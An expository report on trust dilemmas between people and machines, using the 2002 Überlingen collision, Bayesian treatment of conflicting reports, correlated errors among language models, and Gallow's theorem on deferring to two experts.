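# Trust dilemmas with autonomous systems: when trusting one party means distrusting another

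## What makes a choice of whom to trust a dilemma

In this report, a trust dilemma is a choice in which two or more parties each have a claim to a person's trust and the person cannot honour every claim. The parties may be people, machines or both. Such choices arise wherever a machine and a human both give instructions or judgements. One preceded the collision of two aircraft over southern Germany in 2002, and investigators have documented it almost to the second.

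### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed at right angles near Überlingen, a town on Lake Constance. A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev TU154M was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. A DHL Boeing 757 freighter was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with only its two pilots aboard. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. His colleague had gone to rest, maintenance work had disabled the visual alarm that warns of converging aircraft, and the controller was moving between two workstations to bring a late Airbus in to Friedrichshafen.

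Both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system called TCAS. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, explains that TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates the time until their closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a traffic advisory when that time drops below 48 seconds and a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, at 35 seconds. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The designers assumed that pilots would respond within five seconds, before consulting air traffic control.

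Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) reconstructed what happened next from the flight recorders, radar data and radio traffic in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Both cockpits heard the traffic advisory at 21:34:42 UTC. The Tupolev's crew had been discussing the other aircraft on their display for more than a minute. At 21:34:49 the controller ordered them to descend to 35,000 feet and to hurry because of crossing traffic. His transmission lasted just under eight seconds. Before it ended, the instructor in the right-hand seat, whom the BFU regards as the pilot in command, had told the pilot flying to descend. At 21:34:56 the pilot flying pushed the control column forward, and in the same second TCAS issued a climb command to the Tupolev and a descend command to the Boeing.

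The appendices, which begin with the BFU's *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, put the start of the descent two seconds earlier. Chris Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, found some minor inconsistencies in the English version of the report. With either timing, the decision to descend came before the advisory to climb.

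Three seconds after the advisory, the copilot, who sat behind the pilots and had no assigned function on this flight, pointed out that TCAS "says 'climb'". The pilot in command replied: "He is guiding us down." The copilot asked: "Descend?" At 21:35:02 the pilot flying pulled the column, and for a moment the descent stopped steepening. Then the controller, who had heard no acknowledgement, repeated his order. The crew acknowledged it at once, and at 21:35:05 the pilot flying pushed the column forward again. The controller added that there was traffic at their two o'clock, but the Boeing was to their left, at ten o'clock.

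The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls while his copilot was in the lavatory. He switched off the autopilot about two seconds after his TCAS advisory and was descending at 1,500 feet per minute twelve seconds later. At 21:35:10 TCAS issued an instruction to descend faster. At 21:35:19 the Boeing's crew reported a "TCAS descent" to Zurich, but the controller had turned back to the Airbus and did not hear it. At 21:35:24 the Tupolev's TCAS issued an instruction to climb harder, and its copilot again remarked that the instruction was to climb. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32, at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

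Eurocontrol specialists later simulated the encounter. From their work, the BFU concluded that TCAS had behaved as designed in both aircraft, and that the first pair of advisories would have kept them safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The BFU also judged that the controller's order, though late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS.

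### Trust, distrust and reliance

Even if the Tupolev's crew trusted the controller, it does not follow that they distrusted TCAS.

Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to act as needed. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar definition. The trustor is the party that makes itself dependent, and the trustee is the party it depends on. Distrust is the expectation that a party is unreliable or ill-intentioned, so a person who has never formed a view of a machine neither trusts nor distrusts it. Reliance is acting on what a party says or does, whatever one feels about that party.

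People sometimes rely on a party they distrust, or decline to rely on one they trust. A passenger on an empty road at night may rely on a taxi driver she thinks is reckless because there is no other taxi. A pilot may land by hand to keep in practice even though he trusts the autopilot entirely. Someone whose two trusted advisers disagree has to decline the advice of one, but may think no worse of that adviser. The Tupolev's crew seem to have been in this last position. The BFU assumes that they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend, and it attributes the captain's persistence to his having no doubt about the controller's order. He acted against TCAS, but there is little evidence that he distrusted it.

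Reliance also comes in degrees. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller's order to descend, but they continued below the assigned 35,000 feet at about 1,900 feet per minute. In a dissenting statement printed with the *Reconstruction of flightpath*, Switzerland wanted this listed as a further immediate cause.

A human-autonomy team is a group of people and machines that pursue a shared goal, with the machines making some of the decisions themselves. Lyons and colleagues distinguish autonomy from automation, which does a narrow, well-defined job within limits set by its designers or operators. In their example, a pilot readily leaves the flying to an autopilot but would recoil from a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot can easily verify what the autopilot does, but with the drone he must also believe that it will protect him when he cannot check. TCAS counts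 as automation because its advisories follow from fixed logic. Lyons and colleagues note that whether a machine counts as autonomous depends largely on how the person sees it. A dilemma can arise with either kind of machine, since even one with no goals of its own can give an order that contradicts a person's.

### The options, and what makes them a dilemma

With two parties, A and B, a trustor has four options. For the Tupolev's crew A was the controller and B was TCAS.

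| Option | What it meant in the cockpit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on A | Descend | Collision, because the Boeing was descending too |
| Rely on B | Climb | Safe separation, with the Boeing obeying its own advisory |
| Rely on both | Climb and descend at once | Impossible |
| Rely on neither | Hold 36,000 feet | Safe only if the Boeing moved, which the crew could not know |

A way out of a dilemma helps a trustor only if the trustor can tell that it is safe, and the Tupolev's crew could not tell that holding level was safe. At 21:34:56 they knew that the controller and TCAS had both instructed them to leave their level, and that the other aircraft was at the same height. The Tupolev would probably have passed above the Boeing if it had held level, because the Boeing lost about 1,100 feet before the impact, although part of that loss came from TCAS reacting to the Tupolev's own descent.

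A choice among four options of this kind is a dilemma when both parties have a real claim to be followed, the claims are incompatible, and there is no safe way to abstain or wait. The crew's problem would have been much easier if any one of these conditions had been absent.

Both the controller and TCAS had a claim to the crew's trust. The controller was licensed and responsible for that airspace, and a controller's instructions are in principle binding on a crew. TCAS was working correctly, and it issues a resolution advisory only when other protections appear to have failed. The crew's own rules supported both. The Tupolev's operations manual described correctly executing air traffic control's instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision. The BFU also found a clear prohibition on manoeuvres contrary to an advisory, but no clear directive on what to do when the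 two conflicted. Russia's dissenting statement gives a further reason for following the controller: he had just told the crew that the traffic was at 36,000 feet, which was above them by then, so climbing would have looked like climbing towards it. That information was already out of date, since the Boeing had dropped to about 35,600 feet. If the crew had known that their TCAS unit was faulty, or if the voice on the radio had belonged to somebody with no authority over them, only one party would have had a claim to their trust, and they could have followed it without hesitation.

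The controller's order and the TCAS advisory conflicted almost by chance. TCAS gives only vertical instructions, so if the controller had ordered a turn, the Tupolev's crew could have turned and climbed. If he had sent the Boeing down and left the Tupolev alone, his order would have agreed with both advisories. TCAS told the Tupolev to climb because the Boeing was roughly 50 feet lower and the logic avoids making flight paths cross.

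The crew also lacked time. The aircraft were closing at more than 700 knots and were about 13 kilometres apart when the resolution advisories came. The BFU ruled out avoidance by eye at that speed in the dark. Given several minutes, the crew could have told Zurich what TCAS was showing and asked for confirmation. The copilot's "Descend?" was the beginning of such a check, but there was no time to finish it. The nose was already going down, so the crew were following the controller's order even while they questioned it. The BFU calculated that the controller would have had to give that order by 21:33:49, a minute earlier than he did, to preserve the prescribed separation. TCAS would then not have issued an advisory that conflicted with his order.

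### Where the incompatibility comes from

Two parties can be impossible to trust together for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

The two parties may make contradictory reports. The controller placed the conflicting traffic at the Tupolev's two o'clock, to the right, while the copilot, when asked where the traffic was, said it was on the left. Better evidence can settle a factual disagreement like this, for instance if somebody looks out of the window or checks a third instrument.

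The two parties may give incompatible commands, or try to control the same thing in different ways. "Descend" and "climb" are neither true nor false, and on the BFU's findings each belonged to a workable plan. The controller's plan was for the Tupolev to descend while the Boeing stayed level, whereas TCAS's advisories called for the Tupolev to climb while the Boeing descended. More accurate knowledge of where the aircraft were would not have reconciled the plans, because two authorities were directing one aircraft independently. The controller did not know that TCAS had issued any advisory, and TCAS could not take his order into account.

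A dilemma can also arise because the parties have opposed interests. Suppose a small manufacturer sells through two rival online marketplaces, each of which uses negotiating software. Each program needs the manufacturer's cost figures to offer good terms, but would also use them to take sales from the other marketplace. Even if both programs report every fact truthfully and never give conflicting instructions, the manufacturer cannot confide fully in both, because one marketplace's gain is the other's loss. At Überlingen, by contrast, the controller, both crews and the designers of TCAS all wanted the aircraft to avoid a collision.

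Real cases combine these sources. The Tupolev's crew received contradictory commands and then, within seconds, a contradictory report that unsettled them further. Identifying which source is causing the problem is still useful, because a more accurate instrument does little to resolve a conflict between two chains of command, and settling who is in command does not reconcile rivals' interests.

### A different problem with the same name

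Some authors use "trust dilemma" for the stag hunt, a problem in game theory that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Two hunters can catch a stag if both keep to their posts. Either can leave and catch a hare alone, but then the other gets nothing. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare 3, and catching nothing 0. A hunter who thinks his partner will stay with probability *p* expects 4*p* from staying and 3 from leaving, so staying is better only if *p* is greater than 3/4. Both staying is a stable outcome because neither hunter gains by leaving alone. Both hunting hares is also stable, but it leaves them worse off.

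The hunter in the stag hunt only has to decide whether to trust one partner, and if he has doubts, he can hunt a hare instead. The Tupolev's crew had to choose between two parties and had no safe alternative like the hare. Reassurance about his partner would solve the hunter's problem, but reassurance that both the controller and TCAS were trustworthy would not have helped the crew decide which one to follow.

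### Four answers and two questions of fact

There are four main views on how to handle such choices. The first is that the trustor should follow whichever party is more reliable in the situation at hand. The second is that a rule should settle in advance whose instruction prevails, as the BFU urged for TCAS advisories three months after the collision. The third is that designers should build systems in which nobody has to choose. The fourth is that the trustor should consider the parties' goals, since two opposing machines that each serve their own side faithfully can produce a result that is bad for both. The disagreement is partly about facts. One open question is whom people follow when a human and a machine give conflicting instructions. If people favour one or the other regardless of its record, advice to follow the more reliable party will often fail, and a fixed rule or a better design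 would help more. The other open question is whether trusting one party more means trusting the other less. If so, a crew that comes to trust a machine may trust the controller less on every later flight. Otherwise, the conflict need not outlast the choice itself.

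## The view that the more reliable party should be followed

The most straightforward advice to someone caught between two parties is to follow whichever is more likely to be right on this occasion. This treats the conflict as a question of evidence. A juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other asks who was at the scene and whose eyesight is better, not which of them outranks the other. The philosopher Alvin Goldman makes this comparison in *Experts* (2001), an article on how laypeople can choose between rival authorities.

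Goldman also explains why a general readiness to trust people cannot settle such a conflict. Some philosophers hold that a hearer may believe what anyone tells her unless she has a reason not to, but this principle supports both conflicting witnesses equally. Only facts about the witnesses can give her a reason to believe one over the other, and a single fact may be enough. For example, someone resting in a parked car with her eyes closed can reasonably believe a voice that describes the passing traffic, but not after she opens her eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

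The same reasoning applies to commands. A crew told to descend can ask how likely descending is to keep them clear of the other aircraft.

### Calibrated trust

In research on machines, this view usually appears as the ideal of calibrated trust, which Lee and See set out in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review for engineers on designing systems that people rely on appropriately. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted their automated navigation system too much. When it malfunctioned, they did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators trusted automatic controllers too little and rejected ones that would have helped them. Lee and See call this second failing distrust. "Undertrust", the term in Hobbs and Li's *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI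 Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), fits better here, because a person can trust a machine less than its abilities justify without expecting it to fail.

A person's trust can be right on average and still be useless in a conflict, so Lee and See add two measures. Resolution is how sharply trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A user who feels almost the same about a machine that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust follows particular functions and particular moments. A driver may have good reason to trust a navigation system about the shortest route but not about whether the road has flooded since this morning. Somebody choosing between two parties needs specificity most, because she has to judge them on one question at one time.

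Later work goes further in that direction. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) treats calibration as tracking a system's capability under the conditions users meet, and gives little weight to how much they trust it overall. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) assigns part of the judgement to an algorithm that learns from past outcomes when a user should trust or distrust an agent's opinion.

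Other authors doubt that calibration is enough. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review by an American expert committee, cites conflicting results on whether calibrated trust improves performance. It also points out that a person may be right to rely on a machine that performs worse than she would, if this frees her attention for something more important. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow a machine's predictions. A small calculation shows that such a count can be badly misleading.

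### Two sources and one decision

Suppose A and B each report whether there is a threat. A is right 90% of the time and B 80%, whether or not a threat exists, and their errors are independent. Before either reports, the probability of a threat is 50%. A then reports a threat and B reports none.

If there is a threat, A is right and B is wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If there is no threat, A is wrong and B is right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

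P(threat) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

The trustor should believe A, but with less than the 90% confidence she would have had if A had reported alone. She cannot adopt both parties' probabilities when they differ, but she can use both to adjust her own.

The choice also depends on how much harm each error does. If missing a real threat does 10 units of harm, a needless manoeuvre does 1, and the probability of a threat is *p*, then staying on course does 10*p* units of harm on average and manoeuvring does 1 − *p*. Manoeuvring does less harm on average whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

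If the reports are reversed, so that A reports no threat and B reports a threat, the probability of a threat is 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. A is still more likely to be right. But staying on course has an expected loss of 3.1, compared with 0.69 for manoeuvring, so the trustor should act on B's warning even though B is less reliable and probably wrong.

A trustor can therefore rely on one party while rating the other more reliable, as this trustor does when she believes A but follows B's recommendation. A researcher who counted whose advice she took would wrongly conclude that she trusted B more or that her trust was badly calibrated. Following the more reliable party is sound only when the two possible mistakes would be about equally bad. On the evidential view, the trustor should combine the reports and then weigh how bad each mistake would be.

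The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a threat is as likely as not. If only one encounter in a hundred involves a threat, the same pair of reports puts the probability of a threat at about 0.4%, and the trustor should stay on course. With these costs, B's warning justifies a manoeuvre against A's advice only if the prior probability of a threat is above about 18%.

Needless manoeuvres can also do more harm than they seem to. Hobbs and Li report that frequent false alarms lead people to turn a system off, and they cite a pilot who thought one mistake by an automatic ground collision avoidance system would probably be enough. A false alarm then reduces the crew's future protection and wastes a little fuel. If this raised the harm of a needless manoeuvre from 1 to 5, the threshold would rise to one third, and the trustor should disregard B's warning after all.

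There may be no single answer to which party is more reliable, because a machine's warnings and its silence can differ in strength as evidence, and a single accuracy figure hides that difference. Suppose a third party, C, is an oversensitive alarm that detects 99% of threats but also goes off in 30% of safe cases. With an even prior it is right about 85% of the time, less often than A. Its warnings are weak evidence, but its silence is very strong evidence, because it hardly ever stays silent when there is a threat. If A warns and C is silent, the probability of a threat is only about 11%, so C's silence outweighs A's warning. The trustor should still, narrowly, manoeuvre if missing a threat is ten times as bad as manoeuvring unnecessarily. Lee and See describe a related distinction, drawn by the researcher Joachim Meyer, between automation whose normal signal indicates that all is well and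 automation that alerts operators to a hazard.

### What a disagreement reveals about the parties

In the cases so far, the trustor knows exactly how reliable A and B are. Usually she does not, so a conflict between them gives her evidence about their reliability as well as about the threat.

Suppose B's 80% is an average over two possibilities. B has a two-thirds chance of working properly, in which case it is right 95% of the time, and a one-third chance of having a fault, in which case it is right 50% of the time. A is right 90% of the time, as before. The two will disagree on 14% of questions if B is working properly and on half if B has a fault. One disagreement lowers the probability that B is working properly from 67% to about 36%, and the trustor should lower B's expected accuracy on the next question from 80% to about 66%. The probability that A is right on the present question stays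 at 0.69, because the 80% already allowed for a possible fault.

If she were unsure of A as well, the disagreement would count against both parties, and more against the one she knew less about. Something similar can happen when a machine corrects a human. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) observes that when an AI system corrects an expert adviser, the correction may reassure the client that the process catches errors, while also showing that the adviser needed correcting.

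This kind of updating is rational, but it can become circular. A trustor who starts out confident in A will mark B down whenever the two disagree, and will eventually have a long record of B's "errors" that consists only of disagreements with A. She needs some outcomes that she can check without asking either of them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the danger in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by using one language model to judge others, treating its answers as correct. Models less accurate than the judge scored too high, because the judge accepted wrong answers that it shared. Models more accurate than the judge lost marks for correct answers to questions that the judge got wrong.

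### When the parties share their mistakes

Independence is the most fragile assumption in the example. Goldman gives the general argument with two people, X and Y, who both believe some claim H. How far their agreement should raise a listener's confidence depends on how much likelier it is if H is true than if H is false. This ratio is the product of two others:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)]

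If Y always copies X, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is no more likely to do so when X is right than when X is wrong. The agreement helps the listener only if Y had some chance of noticing X's mistake.

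Shared mistakes also change what can be inferred from a disagreement. In the table, A is always right 90% of the time and B 80%, but how often they are wrong together varies.

| How the errors are related | Both wrong | They disagree | A is right when they disagree | Both are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2% | 26% | 69% | 97% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 8% | 14% | 86% | 91% |
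| B makes every mistake that A makes | 10% | 10% | 100% | 89% |

As A and B share more of their errors, their agreement becomes less reassuring. They also conflict less often, but when they do, the more accurate party is more likely to be right. A warning from B alone also becomes weaker evidence. With an error correlation of 0.5, it implies a 14% chance of a threat, down from 31%. That still justifies a manoeuvre if missing a threat is ten times as bad as manoeuvring unnecessarily, but once B shares about nine tenths of A's errors, B's warning is no longer enough. The National Academies' review makes the related point that calibrating trust between a person and a machine does not matter when both do well and badly on the same cases, because switching from one to the other gains almost nothing.

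Kim and colleagues compared 71 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A person who consults two of the best systems may therefore get a less independent second opinion than someone who consults two mediocre ones.

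In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he cites for human forecasters. The 0.77 probably exaggerates the models' shared bias, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models faced the same outcomes. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure without sharing any mistaken belief. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter measure. It takes the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. For A and B, that share would be 7% if their errors were independent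 and 36% if the errors had a correlation of 0.5.

Machines can also fail together because they depend on the same input. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) describes the two Boeing 737 Max crashes. In each, a faulty reading from a sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. A second program reading that sensor would have confirmed the first one's mistake. Hobbs and Li note that most aircraft carry three or four copies of critical systems and combine their outputs by vote, but they doubt this is the best remedy for AI, which can fail in unfamiliar ways.

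### Whether a layperson can rank the parties

All these calculations require figures for each party's accuracy, and the main objection to the evidential view is that the trustor may have no way to get them. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem. The novice cannot check the experts' answers herself, because she consulted them for knowledge she lacked. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, agrees that she is very unlikely to succeed by trying to settle the disputed issue herself. She must instead judge the experts, and Goldman examines five kinds of evidence she could use. Each is harder to use when one of the experts is a machine.

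A novice choosing between two experts can listen to their arguments. Even if she cannot follow the technical steps, she may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may show only practice in debate. A language model produces such replies easily on any subject, so they are weak evidence of its knowledge. TCAS, the aircraft collision avoidance system, gives instructions without reasons, so pilots have no arguments to assess.

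She can count how many other experts agree with each side, but the count means little if the experts all learned from the same source. Models trained on much the same text are a clear example.

She can look at credentials, which Goldman treats as a record of other experts' approval. Conventional avionics must meet a demanding standard, which Hobbs and Li put at around one catastrophic fault in a billion for civil aircraft. Language models have benchmark scores instead. *CRiDiT* (2026) objects that a benchmark measures general capability rather than capability on the task at hand, and reduces it to a single number whose components can't be revised separately as new evidence comes in.

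The novice can ask who stands to gain. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. A machine may have no interests of its own, but as Lee and See point out, it embodies the intentions of its designers, so the novice has to consider the interests of whoever built it.

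Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice can use them because many expert claims become easy to check later. Few people can predict whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day can tell whether the prediction was right. Similarly, a car owner who knows nothing about engines can see that the car runs after the repair.

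Machines seem well suited to this test because they can answer thousands of questions and log the results, but small samples can mislead. If A is right 90% of the time and B 80%, B will still score at least as well as A on about one in four 20-question tests. Collision warnings are also hard to score, because a crew that obeys one seldom learns what would have happened otherwise. Software also changes, so an earlier track record may not apply. According to Christianson and colleagues, Boeing trusted the new 737 Max software partly because earlier flight-control systems had been reliable. That inference failed because the earlier systems used different software to do a different job.

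A trustor who cannot rank the parties can sometimes still decide what to do. If missing a real danger is ten times as bad as manoeuvring needlessly, and danger is as likely as not before any warning, she should manoeuvre if either A or B warns her. Swapping their accuracies would not change that decision. The objection matters when the two possible mistakes are about equally bad, because the decision then depends on who is more likely to be right. The Tupolev's crew faced this problem, since climbing into the Boeing would have been as deadly as descending into it. Their one strong piece of evidence was the way TCAS coordinates its instructions, not its track record. To use it, they would have had to infer from "climb", within a few seconds, that the crew of any other aircraft with TCAS were being told to descend.

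## Why full trust in two disagreeing parties is inconsistent

A trustor who cannot rank two parties might decide to trust them both. She plans to believe whichever one she hears from, and to settle on something in between if she hears from both and they differ. This plan contradicts itself if the parties might disagree, even if they have not yet disagreed about anything.

### Gallow's theorem

Gallow (2018), in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, proved this for two weather forecasters, Al and Bert. Let A be the probability of rain that Al announces and B the probability that Bert announces. The trustor has heard neither forecast yet, and she wants her beliefs to meet three conditions:

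- If she learns only that A is *a*, her own probability of rain becomes *a*.
- If she learns only that B is *b*, her own probability of rain becomes *b*.
- If she learns both, her probability becomes a weighted average, α*a* + β*b*, where the weights α and β are fixed, positive and add up to 1.

She defers to Al or Bert when she takes his figure as her own. She can use the weights to favour one of them, perhaps because of his record. Gallow showed that no set of probabilities meets all three conditions unless she is certain that the two forecasts will be identical. Bradley (2017) proved the same result independently in *Learning from Others*.

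The conditions can conflict even though they cover different situations, because Bert has a forecast even when the trustor has not heard it. Her probability after hearing only Al must equal the average of the probabilities she would have after hearing Bert as well, weighted by how likely each of Bert's forecasts is. In the same way, a school's average mark is the average of its class averages, weighted by class size. The probabilities she plans to hold after hearing both forecasts therefore limit the probability she can hold after hearing only Al's.

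In Gallow's example, a friend saw both forecasts this morning and remembers that each man gave the figure 1/3, but not whether he gave it for rain or for dry weather. Each man's probability of rain is therefore either 1/3 or 2/3. If both say 1/3, the trustor wants to believe 1/3, and if both say 2/3, she wants to believe 2/3. The problem arises when Al says 1/3 and Bert says 2/3. Because she trusts Al, her probability of rain given that he says 1/3 must be 1/3. It is already 1/3 when Bert agrees with him, so it must also be 1/3 when Bert says 2/3. By the same reasoning, trusting Bert requires her probability to be 2/3 when he says 2/3 and Al says 1/3. Her probability of rain would then have to be both 1/3 and 2/3. She can avoid this contradiction only by giving the disagreement zero probability. The argument doesn't depend on how she weights the two forecasts, only on the assumption that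 she adopts any figure on which both men agree.

The general proof, for fixed weights, takes three steps. In it, E denotes an average over everything the trustor thinks possible, so E[B | A = *a*] is the average forecast she expects from Bert once she knows that Al's forecast is *a*.

She first works out her probability of rain after hearing only Al in two ways. Because she defers to him, it is *a*. Because she will average the forecasts when she hears Bert too, it is also α*a* plus β times the forecast she expects from Bert:

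*a* = α*a* + β E[B | A = *a*]

Subtracting α*a* from both sides leaves β*a* on the left, since 1 − α = β. Dividing by β gives E[B | A = *a*] = *a*. So whatever Al says, she must expect Bert to say the same on average. Swapping the roles of Al and Bert gives E[A | B = *b*] = *b*.

Next she considers the product of the two forecasts. When Al says *a*, she expects Bert's forecast to average *a* too, so the product averages *a*². Averaging over all Al's possible forecasts gives E[AB] = E[A²]. The same reasoning starting from Bert's forecasts gives E[AB] = E[B²].

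Finally she works out the average squared gap between the forecasts:

E[(A − B)²] = E[A²] − 2E[AB] + E[B²] = 0

The squared gap is never negative, so its average can be zero only if the gap is zero with probability 1, which means she must be certain that Al and Bert will agree.

After the first step, the argument no longer depends on whether it rains. Gallow points out that the trustor has to treat each man's forecast as an unbiased guide to the other's. But when either Al's or Bert's forecast is unusually low, the other's is probably less extreme, just as very tall parents tend to have less exceptionally tall children and very tall children tend to have less exceptionally tall parents.

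### Other ways of splitting the difference

Another way to compromise is logarithmic pooling, which averages the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities. This gives more influence to a party that considers an event nearly impossible. If Al says 1% and Bert says 50%, then with equal weights the plain average is 25.5%, while logarithmic pooling gives about 9%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that logarithmic pooling typically does better than plain averaging on real data.

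Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, extended Gallow's theorem to every strictly convex rule, so switching to another such rule does not avoid the contradiction. A rule is strictly convex if its result lies strictly between the two forecasts when they differ and equals the shared forecast when they agree. Wroński and Gyenis assume that each forecaster has a finite list of possible forecasts, which Gallow did not need to assume. This restriction matters little in practice, since a forecaster who announces whole percentages has only 101 to choose from.

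The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains why informally in a 2019 blog post, also called *How to serve two epistemic masters*. Suppose neither man ever forecasts less than 1%, and Al forecasts 1% today. Bert's forecast is then at least 1%, and so is any compromise between the two. If Bert's forecast might be higher, the average compromise across his possible forecasts is above 1%, but deferring to Al requires that average to be exactly 1%. The trustor must therefore be certain that Bert will also forecast 1%. Once the two men always agree on their lowest forecast, the same argument applies to the next lowest, and so on.

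Consulting more parties does not remove the inconsistency. Zhang proves a version of the result for any finite number of experts in *A Trilemma about Deference, Judgment Aggregation and Disagreement*. The proof covers every rule that keeps the trustor within the range of the experts' opinions and lets her adopt the most extreme opinion only if all of them share it.

### When trust in one party depends on the other

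Wroński and Gyenis noticed a stranger consequence. A child with a mild peanut allergy took one cookie at random from a bowl at kindergarten, and his parent wants to know whether it had a peanut butter filling. Dan, a teacher, remembers only the cookie's colour, and knows that 60% of the black cookies and 40% of the white ones had the filling. His colleague Eve remembers only its shape, and knows that 30% of the square cookies and 70% of the round ones had it.

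If the parent uses any strictly convex rule, she cannot fully trust Eve, because when Eve says 30%, Dan must say 40% or 60%, so every compromise is above 30%. She can fully trust Dan, because Eve's figures lie on both sides of his. The parent therefore cannot fully trust a forecaster who says 30% or 70% when the other says 40% or 80%, but she can when the other says 20% or 90%, even though nothing about the first forecaster has changed. Wroński and Gyenis find this troubling and lean towards concluding that adopting someone's probability does not properly capture what it is to trust them.

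The bowl itself suggests a different culprit. Wroński and Gyenis give a set of probabilities that fits both teachers, and for 100 cookies it comes to this:

| Cookie | Number in the bowl | Number filled | Share filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and square | 27 | 6 | 22% |
| White and round | 23 | 14 | 61% |
| Black and square | 23 | 9 | 39% |
| Black and round | 27 | 21 | 78% |

Dan is exactly right about colour and Eve is exactly right about shape, so the parent can fully trust either of them alone. But if Dan says 40% and Eve says 30%, the cookie was white and square, and the right figure is 22%. This is lower than both estimates because colour and shape are separate pieces of evidence against the filling, and any compromise between 30% and 40% ignores part of that evidence.

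The probabilities in the table follow a non-convex rule called upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". It combines forecasts *a* and *b* into *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)), which can be higher or lower than both. Wroński and Gyenis show that upco does not always work. If one party only forecasts 70% or 80% and the other only 60% or 90%, every pair of forecasts combines to a figure higher than both, so after hearing 80% from the first party, the trustor's probability must average more than 80%.

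The formula fails here because it assumes a 50% prior. Two parties whose forecasts never fall below 60% cannot both be trustworthy about an event that happens half the time. If the event happens 75% of the time, and the parties' evidence is independent given the outcome, Bayes' theorem combines forecasts of 80% and 60% into about 67%, and forecasts of 80% and 90% into about 92%. The average of these two results, weighted by how often each pair of forecasts occurs, is exactly 80%, so the trustor can fully trust both parties when using the right base rate.

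### Which condition to give up

Schwarz concludes that we should abandon the averaging condition. He wants to keep both kinds of deference because both seem required in a case like the following. A person should match her belief to the objective chance of rain if she knows it, and to the opinion she will hold tomorrow if she knows that. Suppose the chance is 80%. If she will see rain tomorrow, she should adopt her future certainty. If she will learn nothing new and stay at 60%, she should go by the chance. If fog will leave her at 70%, something like 75% may be right. No single rule covers these cases, and Schwarz gives probabilities for them that satisfy both kinds of deference.

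Bradley also rejects averaging for experts who hold different information, and he shows that fixed weights cannot be right. If a trustor defers to an expert who gives an event zero probability, her own probability must be zero whatever a second expert says, so the second expert's weight must be zero. If the second expert is the one who gives zero, the first expert's weight must be zero instead, so no fixed weights fit both cases. Averaging also takes no account of whether the experts formed their opinions independently.

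Wroński and Gyenis explored another approach, higher-order probability, in which a statement such as "the expert's probability of rain is 80%" is itself an event with a probability. The trustor can then defer to two experts, but her opinion after hearing both can look bizarre. One of their examples works like the roll of a fair die. One expert learns that the die shows 3 or 4, so gives 3 a probability of 1/2. The other learns that it shows 1, 2 or 3, so gives 3 a probability of 1/3. A trustor who hears both figures and knows what each expert could have learned should be certain that the die shows 3.

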